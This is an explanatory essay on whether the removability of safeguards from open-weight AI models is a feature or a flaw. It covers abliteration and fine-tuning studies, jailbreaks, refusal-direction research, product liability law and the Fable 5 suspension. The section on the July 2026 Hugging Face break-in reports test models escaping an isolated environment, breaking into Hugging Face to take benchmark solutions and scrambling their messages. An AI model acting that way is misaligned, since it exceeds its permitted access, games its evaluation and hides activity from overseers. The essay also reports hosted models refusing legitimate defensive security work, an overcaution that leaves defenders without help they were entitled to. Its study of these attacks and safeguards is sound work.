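# Is the ability to remove safeguards a feature or a flaw of open-weight AI?

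## What open weights are, and why their safeguards can be removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss language models that OpenAI published in August 2025. The weights of a closed model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, stay on the provider's machines, and people can use the model only through the provider's service. Developers of both kinds add safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. Unlike users of a closed model, people who download an open-weight model control the copy they run and can remove its safeguards.

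"Open-weight" and "open source" differ slightly in meaning, although press reports often treat them as equivalent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out a scale of access in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries. The scale runs from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, training data and code. Most published models fall partway along it, because the developer releases the finished weights but keeps the data and training code. Llama's licence also limits what users may do. These differences matter little for removing safeguards, because having the weights is enough.

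Developers and users have ordinary reasons to want open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few universities or small firms could afford. With open weights, they can adapt an existing model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines without sending patients' records to a third party.

### Weights and refusal training

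A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights, which fit in a 60.8 GiB file. An ordinary laptop can store a file of that size. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

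Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, across trillions of fragments, and each error shifts the weights slightly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and decline certain requests.

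Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer gives the model such requests and reinforces answers that turn them down, until the model usually refuses. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts is also fine-tuning it.

A model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The model has no separate refusal component that a developer could lock before publishing the rest, and anyone who can edit the weights can change that tendency.

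### The layers around a closed model

A provider that keeps its weights private does not have to rely on refusal training alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship: trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats. A classifier here is a separate program that sorts requests or answers into acceptable and suspect ones.

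Anthropic's products show that safeguards can be separate from a model's weights. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with Fable, the version for general use, having additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, classifiers check every prompt to Fable 5 for requests in a handful of sensitive fields, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026). A flagged request is either refused or passed to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told if it is passed on. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this layer a configuration applied when the model runs, distinct from the weights. Two customers can therefore use identical weights under different restrictions, and a thief who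 copied the weights would not get the classifiers.

The outer layers also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks get past them. Account monitoring misses some kinds of misuse, and enforcement sometimes shuts out people who do useful safety research. Still, the provider can see much of what happens on its service, change a filter quickly and close an account.

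### What survives a download

Only what is in the weights travels with them.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In the weights, as knowledge the model never acquired | Remains, though the holder can try to train the knowledge in |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Remains until the holder alters it |
| Filters on requests and answers | In software around the model | Absent unless the holder installs them; the holder can also switch them off |
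| Monitoring of accounts | On the provider's servers | Absent, since the user needs no account with the developer to run the model |
| Corrections and withdrawal | On the provider's servers | Out of the developer's reach for every copy already made |

OpenAI concedes in the gpt-oss model card that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that businesses that want the protections of its hosted products may have to rebuild them. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people build the systems that use the model.

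Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month when the paper appeared. Hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which store models and code for public download, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for casual users. But anyone who has kept a copy can still use and share it.

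Refusal training is the one common safeguard against misuse that still works when someone downloads the model. Safeguard removal means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing, and "abliteration" is the popular name for one family of such edits. Here, a "modified model" is an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. Removing them costs much less than training a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

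No open-weight model has yet been shown to resist the removal of its safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a group led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 21 models and could alter every one to comply with harmful requests while largely keeping its general ability. The university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. The 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters each and are sizes and versions of three families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. However, five of them had extra defences that other researchers had designed against this kind of tampering, and preliminary runs on two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave much the same result. Tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards when one has the weights, was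 low in all the models tested.

In the same tests, fine-tuning on harmless material also made models more compliant with harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may therefore weaken its safeguards without intending to or noticing. In this respect, removability (the ability of anyone who holds the weights to remove the safeguards) is tied to the adaptability that people download models for. Some researchers are working on designs that would separate the two.

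### Jailbreaks

In the narrow sense, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the weights. Newspapers often use the word more broadly, for any way around a model's refusals. Jailbreak prompts work on both closed and open-weight models. One public initiative collected over 60,000 successful examples against leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe attackers repeatedly finding new tricks and developers training models to resist them.

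A closed model's provider can respond to jailbreaks because it controls the only copy in use. It can block a prompt that worked yesterday, and the person who wrote the prompt may lose their account. Removing the safeguards from a copy of an open-weight model is permanent for that copy. Sokhansanj also stresses that a jailbreak takes some skill each time, whereas one person can modify an open-weight model and publish it, and everyone who downloads it can then make requests in plain words without that skill.

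Researchers have also found ways to weaken the safeguards of closed models through the fine-tuning services that some providers offer customers. But the provider can screen the training data, and it keeps the altered weights.

### What removal changes in a model

Removing safeguards makes a model answer more often but does not teach it anything about the subject of the question. The clearest evidence comes from tests OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI made a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held steady. The published version had scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it declined to answer, so that score does not show whether it knew the answers.

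The researchers then went further and trained the model to be better at biology and at hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Biology scores rose, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more able. That second kind of training adds skill, and open weights permit it too, but it demands far more than safeguard removal does. (OpenAI was judging its own product here, and the results fed into its decision to publish. It had an interest in a reassuring answer on how dangerous the trained model became. The finding that refusals come off without loss of ability is hardly one a developer would wish for.)

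Clumsy removal of safeguards can make a model less capable. When Hossain and colleagues pushed for compliance regardless of the effect on capability, one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning dropped from 59% to 18%. They counted an alteration as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score, because a model that complies with every request but can't give useful answers poses little threat.

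Modified models comply with many more unsafe requests than unmodified ones, but not with all of them. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, and the unmodified ones 19.2%. The modified models' failures included garbled answers and technical errors. Size made little difference, as some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. However, a small model may comply with a request and get the answer wrong. Compliance rates also don't measure what researchers call uplift, which is how much a compliant model adds to what a person could do with the other means available.

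### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. The report also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models now outnumber models modified by other methods.

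The fullest survey, by Sokhansanj, is older. It searched the names, tags and descriptions of repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face keeps models, for words suggesting that safeguards had been removed. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of that year, Casper reported about 7,000 from a search for just two words, "uncensored" and "abliterated". These figures can't be read as a trend because they were gathered differently. NPR's covers one family of edits, while Sokhansanj's search included broader terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock". Labels also show what a model's maker probably intended, which may differ from what the model does. Only NPR's two figures are directly comparable, and they show tenfold growth in about two years.

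Sokhansanj also recorded 43.1 million downloads. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that users of the tool had created more than 3,500 modified models, which people had downloaded 13 million times. The article, which appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), gives no independent count.

The modified models made up less than half a percent of the over 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time of the 2025 survey. Their combined downloads were slightly higher than the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified model in Alibaba's Qwen series. Five accounts served 60.6% of the modified models' downloads.

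Download counts also do not show how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish figures per person, and somebody who runs a model on a newly rented machine each morning may add one to the count every day. The counts can also be too low, since they miss copies passed between friends, and 837 of the repositories in the survey had no download figures. A downloaded model runs on its holder's computer, needs no internet connection and does not send back data about its use, so the counts do not show whether the holder is a security researcher, a novelist, a hobbyist or a criminal. Evidence of actual misuse comes from other sources, such as police work and monitoring of forums.

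People who study these models closely tend to see both benefits and risks in open weights. Casper, who works on making safeguards harder to remove, credits open weights with enabling a great deal of safety research and says it is hard to overstate the benefit. Sirisha Rambhatla of the Waterloo group calls her team's results "sobering" but also calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability". Researchers need to be able to inspect and change a model to find out why it refuses requests, or how easily it stops refusing. Anyone else who downloads the file has the same access and can use it to permanently remove the model's safeguards.

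## What it means to call removable safeguards a feature or a flaw

Whether removability is a feature or a flaw depends on the standard applied, and a model can meet one standard but fail another. People who argue about open-weight models use at least three, often without naming them: what the model is for, what the open-source movement expects of software, and what product law requires of manufacturers.

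### Judged by purpose

In everyday speech, a flaw is a property that keeps a thing from serving its purpose. A hole is a flaw in a bucket, but a colander needs holes to drain water. Open-weight models are harder to judge this way because the people involved want different things from them.

Even among developers, aims differ. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, examined the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face. The developer of one seemed to want mainly a small, cheap model. Another model came from a company working towards artificial general intelligence, and a third from a company whose mission is to open the most advanced models to all. Developers who train a model to refuse also want the refusals to hold. For that purpose, a safeguard that can be removed for under $200 is flawed, much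 as a medicine bottle is flawed if a toddler can open it. But if a developer wants to give people a model they can adapt, removability is a by-product of that adaptability.

Users also disagree. A novelist will see removability as a feature if the model refuses to write their villain, as will a security analyst who needs to discuss malware. But it is a flaw for a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it.

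The main weakness of judging flaws by purpose alone is that it leaves out people who have no purpose for the thing being judged. A letter bomb that works as intended would have no flaw by this standard. Similarly, people targeted by a fraudster using a modified model have no purpose for the model, so their safety counts only if the developer has made it one of its aims.

### Judged by the norms of open source

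The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024 (InfoQ, *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI*, 2024). For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, share it with or without changes, and modify it "for any purpose, including to change its output". A refusal is an output, so this freedom includes removing refusals. By this standard, a licence that forbade removing safeguards would be flawed.

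However, most open-weight models do not meet the definition, which also requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers withhold these. Licences such as Llama's also forbid some uses, which conflicts with the definition's "any purpose". Özcan and colleagues doubt that such licences can prevent misuse, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

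A developer who fully met the definition would release the code and information about the training data along with the weights. A well-funded group could then train an equivalent model and skip the stage that teaches it to refuse requests, no matter how well the published weights resisted tampering.

The definition settles what counts as open source, not whether a developer should publish a given model that way. In an early draft, the Open Source Initiative placed ethical and responsible AI outside the definition's scope and welcomed discussion of it, including regulation, as a separate conversation. Version 1.0 lacks that passage, but its preamble justifies openness by citing the massive benefits that followed when people could freely use, share and improve software. A defender who relies on this has to show that models resemble earlier software in the relevant respects. Özcan and colleagues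 think advanced models differ enough that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. "Open source requires it" is therefore a good answer only to someone who already wants the model to be open source.

### Judged by product law

Product law takes account of bystanders. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury if a product's design was defective, even if the product was made exactly as planned.

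American courts have used two main tests for a defective design. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* explains that, under the older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted that test in favour of a risk-utility test. The newer test appears in the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of products law that courts often follow. Under this test, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

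If table saw injuries cost an average of $60 per saw and a $20 guard would prevent half of them, the guard saves $30 for $20, so a saw without one looks defective. If the guard also stops carpenters from making cuts they buy the saw for, that loss counts against the guard and may reverse the result. Jury guidance from the New Jersey Courts requires an alternative design that was "practical, feasible, and safer overall". Under another part of that guidance, a manufacturer wins if it proves that no such design was technically possible at the time, but if one was possible, the jury still has to decide whether leaving it out was unreasonable.

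Lawyers have argued over this requirement for decades. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement's text, defend the requirement in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American case law. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared* calls it "a wish list from manufacturing America" and argues that it is harder on injured people than ordinary negligence law. Applied to AI, it would require an injured person to describe a better model than the one the developer built.

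Nobody has yet demonstrated an open-weight model whose safeguards cannot be removed. A claimant who cannot point to such a model could argue that the developer should have offered the model only as a service, which would have prevented anyone from removing the safeguards. The developer would reply that a service is a different product, since people download weights in order to adapt them and run them offline. American courts have also not settled whether a file of weights is a product.

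Long before AI, courts had to decide who was liable when buyers removed safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a case about a moulding machine whose owner had cut a hole in its safety gate, New York's highest court held that a maker is not liable when someone substantially alters a safe product and the alteration causes the injury. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard a supermarket had removed, the same court recognised an exception for products purposely made to work without their safety feature, and held that makers may have a duty to warn about removing a guard. An open-weight model doesn't fit either case exactly. Its developer does not intend users to remove its refusals, but publishes the model so that people can alter it, and knows that it will work about as well without them.

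### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853, 2024) addresses software directly. It covers products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026, a start date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made one day earlier. A 1985 law still governs older products, which would include gpt-oss.

Under the Directive, software is a product however people obtain it, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information and "mere source code" are not products. The text does not mention weights, so a court may have to decide whether published weights are more like software or more like information. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, and uploading it to an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial.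 A hobbyist who shares a modified model would probably be exempt, but a company that gives away a model may not be, because free supply can still be commercial.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. But the Directive's explanatory recitals limit foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A crime committed with a modified model would seem to fall outside that limit. The Directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, recognised psychological harm and damage to property, so someone who only loses money to a scam has no claim.

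Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. This could shift liability from the developer to whoever removed the safeguards, but only if the removal was outside the developer's control. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence that permits every modification looks much like consent. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of other components merely by making it technically possible, and a court might reason similarly about modifications.

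Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that hardly ever refused, to see what others might do with it. On a literal reading, such a developer has foreseen safeguard removal, so, oddly, the person who later removes the safeguards would not become the manufacturer. The European Union's recitals suggest otherwise, since they treat any change to a product's risk profile as substantial where no other criteria exist.

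Developers also have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they supplied the product. Whether that defence applies here depends on what counts as the defect. It could cover the model's compliance with any request, which began only after someone altered the model, but not the fact that its safeguards could be removed, which was true from the start.

### Removing, publishing and doing harm

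The Directive has separate rules for designing a product, modifying it, supplying the modified product and causing harm with it. In public arguments about safeguards, people often treat these four acts as one.

| What happens | Who does it | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| People gain the capacity to remove safeguards | The developer, by publishing weights | The developer is liable for damage if the design is defective |
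| Someone removes them from a copy | Whoever holds the copy | No liability for the alteration alone |
| Someone publishes the modified model | The modifier, usually through a host | The modifier may count as the manufacturer if the supply is commercial |
| Someone uses it to harm another person | The user | The harmful act does not reduce a developer's liability for an existing defect |

A laboratory that removes the safeguards from one copy of a model to study refusals exposes nobody outside the laboratory to the modified version. If it uploads that version, people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves can use it. Someone can therefore believe that researchers should have the weights and see no harm in altering them, but still consider it reckless to publish the altered model. Someone else might object to the developer's original release and still find nothing wrong with what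 a researcher does with a copy that is already public.

Arguments go wrong when they use evidence about one row to support a conclusion about another. Researchers' need to alter models supports the capacity and the act, but only weakly supports a public collection of ready-made modified models. Criminals' use of modified models shows that some people do harm with them, but whether the developer should have kept the weights private also depends on how much harm there is, how much of it would have happened anyway, and what would have been lost. The rows are connected, because the public could not alter the model without published weights, and the expected harm is a reason not to publish them. But a rule can apply to one row alone. In Sokhansanj's survey, five accounts served most of the downloads of modified models, so a rule about publishing modified models could affect much of that downloading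 without restricting anyone's private experiments.

### Are models neutral tools?

A common defence of open weights is that a model is only a tool, and that whoever uses it is responsible for any harm. Philosophers call the underlying claim the neutrality thesis. Joseph Pitt defended it in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), arguing that values belong to people and can't be found by inspecting an artefact or its plans.

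Critics often start from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built low so that buses could not pass, which kept out poorer and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses. Later scholars have disputed the story, but Winner's broader point that design makes some uses easier and others harder still holds, because a low bridge stops buses whatever its builder intended.

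Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes gave a more exact account in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). Roughly, an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and its properties allow it to do so. On this account, refusal training embodies a concern for safety, but it serves that concern only while whoever holds the weights leaves the training intact. Developers do not make safeguards removable in order to serve crime, so an open-weight model does not embody a criminal purpose. It still makes certain crimes and certain kinds of research easier than a model with intact safeguards would.

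Removing refusals doesn't make a model neutral, because its answers still reflect the text it learned from, the rest of its training and whatever the person who modified it changed.

The tool argument is convincing about blame. A fraudster is responsible for the fraud, and a locksmith's supplier is not responsible for a burglary. The argument is much weaker on what developers should publish, because design affects how often people do harm, even when those people are entirely to blame. Governments restrict the sale of some fertilisers because bomb-makers want them, without assuming that fertiliser has values. A person could accept Pitt's thesis in full and still want some weights kept private.

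Even people who compare models with ordinary software tend to accept some limits on what models will do. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to Anthropic restricting the use of Fable 5 for building competing models, and asks readers to imagine Microsoft doing the same with its tools. Yet he calls the model's limits on hacking and bioweapons well justified. His complaint is about who sets the limits and for whose benefit.

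### A consistency test: the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on two closed models. If a bypassable safeguard is reason enough to restrict a model, open-weight models should face restrictions at least as strict, because users can remove their refusals entirely. Yet the government has announced no comparable order over removable safeguards in an open-weight model, so either something else explains the difference or the policy is inconsistent.

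Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of why it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It released both models on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the order covered allies, foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, while the company had already been keeping foreign adversaries out.

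Capability is the obvious explanation for the difference. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that exposed those abilities could do more damage than a fully compliant but weaker open-weight model. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that the jailbreak had given access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China's access.

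Anthropic's tests do not fit this explanation well. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit. Moonshot has published the weights of other Kimi models, and if K2.7's are public too, people could already download the ability the order was meant to contain. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, and the government has not published its own assessment, but Anthropic's claim about other models is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

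Capability could still explain the order if officials feared what a better jailbreak might expose later, but they gave no such reason in public. Anthropic says the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the company still had no explanation when the controls ended. Zafar also notes that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a political quarrel is another possible cause.

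The government also had leverage over Anthropic that it lacks over published weights, because it could order a company to cut off a service and then ask for a better filter before letting the service resume. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The controls ended on 30 June. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". No developer could make that promise about copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. American export rules also generally exempt technology that is already public. These limits on what a government can enforce are reasons officials might leave open models alone, but they don't show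 that open models are safer.

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it permits, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. These criteria also apply fairly well to safeguard removal. A modified model scores high on the last three, since it complies across many subjects, takes requests in plain words and is often a free download. The first depends on how capable the underlying model is. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a similar lag persists, an open-weight model will eventually match Mythos 5, and anyone who uses capability to justify the difference in treatment will then have to reconsider.

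## The argument from research and cyber defence

Safety researchers and security teams have professional reasons to want models they can alter, or at least run without a provider's restrictions. Researchers want to study aspects of models that a provider's service doesn't let them see. Security teams want a model that will examine malicious code without refusing. Only some of this work requires removing a safeguard.

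Supporters of open weights argue that researchers can answer some safety questions only by looking inside a model or changing its weights. Companies with closed models seldom let outsiders do either, so without open weights, few people outside those companies could gain this knowledge. Supporters say the knowledge protects everyone, including people who use only closed models, because developers can build better safeguards once they know how existing ones work and fail.

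### What researchers learn from open models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study what causes it to refuse requests. When a model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for activation patterns that accompany a behaviour, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the pattern helps to cause the behaviour. An ordinary chat service does not allow this kind of experiment.

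*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, briefly reviews the history of research on refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single pattern controlled whether a model refused, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues disputed that there was only one such pattern and found families of them, each able to produce refusals.

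A model could refuse a request without representing it as harmful, or represent it as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The models normally answered no. They tended to answer yes when the researchers strengthened the internal pattern for harmfulness, but still answered no when the researchers strengthened the pattern for refusal. This suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

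Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented harm. They then built Latent Guard, a detector that uses that representation to flag unsafe requests. It detected several kinds of jailbreak about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for that purpose.

Most of these experiments needed the weights but not the permanent removal of a safeguard, because researchers can read activations or change them temporarily without permanently changing the model. The finding about fine-tuned models did depend on a model that complied, and this finding suggests a detector could still work after someone has trained the refusals away.

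The same research can also help attackers. According to *Minionese*, the 2024 discovery about refusal underlies later jailbreaks as well as later defences. A detector such as Latent Guard does little about deliberate misuse of a downloaded model, because the user can switch it off. Research on open models may therefore do more to protect hosted services than to protect anyone from open models, provided that larger closed models represent harm in a similar way, which outsiders can't check without access to those models.

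Researchers have a stronger need to remove safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. OpenAI found this with gpt-oss. Tests of tamper resistance, such as the Waterloo group's, also require trying to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the risks of open-weight models, because a developer who tests only the published version learns little about what others could turn it into.

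Much of this research uses small models, which may differ from the most capable ones. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave researchers a model closer to the leading ones when it published the weights of R1. Casper and colleagues credit the release with enabling independent safety research on such a model, and cite work by Zhou and colleagues and by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. R1 is good evidence that outsiders use strong open models for safety research when they are available. It is weaker evidence that this research depends on removing safeguards, because a researcher can examine how a model reasons with its safeguards in place.

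### What closed providers allow

Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its provider permits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it.

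Outside testers often get only black-box access to a model, and have days rather than weeks to use it. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and noted that developers still decided what access outsiders got.

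Black-box testing is enough for some purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, but also says that it carries less risk than deeper access and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can ask it for advice many times and check the answers.

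Testing a model only through prompts is less reliable for showing that it lacks a dangerous ability than for showing that it has one. If a tester gets no useful answer, the model may be unable to do the task, it may be refusing, or it may need a better prompt. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and also less likely to overestimate a danger because they had too little time or context.

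The claim that closed providers seldom allow such research was therefore largely true at the start of 2026, but these companies could choose to allow more.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known example used in the argument from cyber defence is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could exploit software vulnerabilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced their refusals for the test and switched off the classifiers that block risky hacking requests in its products. It had also isolated the test environment from the internet, but the models found an unknown vulnerability in the environment's software and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions.

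Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

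The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released in June. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log went to another company. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. GLM 5.2 also helped decode messages that the intruding agents had scrambled. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding.

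CNA's headline, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, slightly overstates what GLM 5.2 did. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion through a separate monitoring system, which also used AI, and its security team cut the agents' network access. GLM 5.2's documented role was in working out what had happened.

Hugging Face does not appear to have removed any safeguards from GLM 5.2. Its disclosure names Z.ai's own release and mentions no modification. The later technical report, as noze describes it, specifies a compressed version from Nvidia. Compression reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights less precisely. It is not meant to change what the model refuses.

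This case is therefore better evidence for open weights than for removing safeguards. Hugging Face needed to avoid a provider's filters, and a downloaded model already runs without them. Refusal training might have led another open-weight model to refuse the same work, and a security team might then have had good reason to alter it, but that did not happen here.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, arguing that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). CNA also quotes him calling for more powerful models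 "without restrictions" for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones".

Andrew Ng reports a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from his team, and Fable's safeguards flagged a scan of the team's own software. So the problem also occurs outside emergencies and with more than one provider.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue". GLM 5.2 helped a defender, but that doesn't show it would have refused an attacker. Attackers and defenders often send much the same requests, and CNA reports that attackers in recent break-ins tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. A provider that relaxes its filters for everyone who claims to be a defender will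 also relax them for some attackers.

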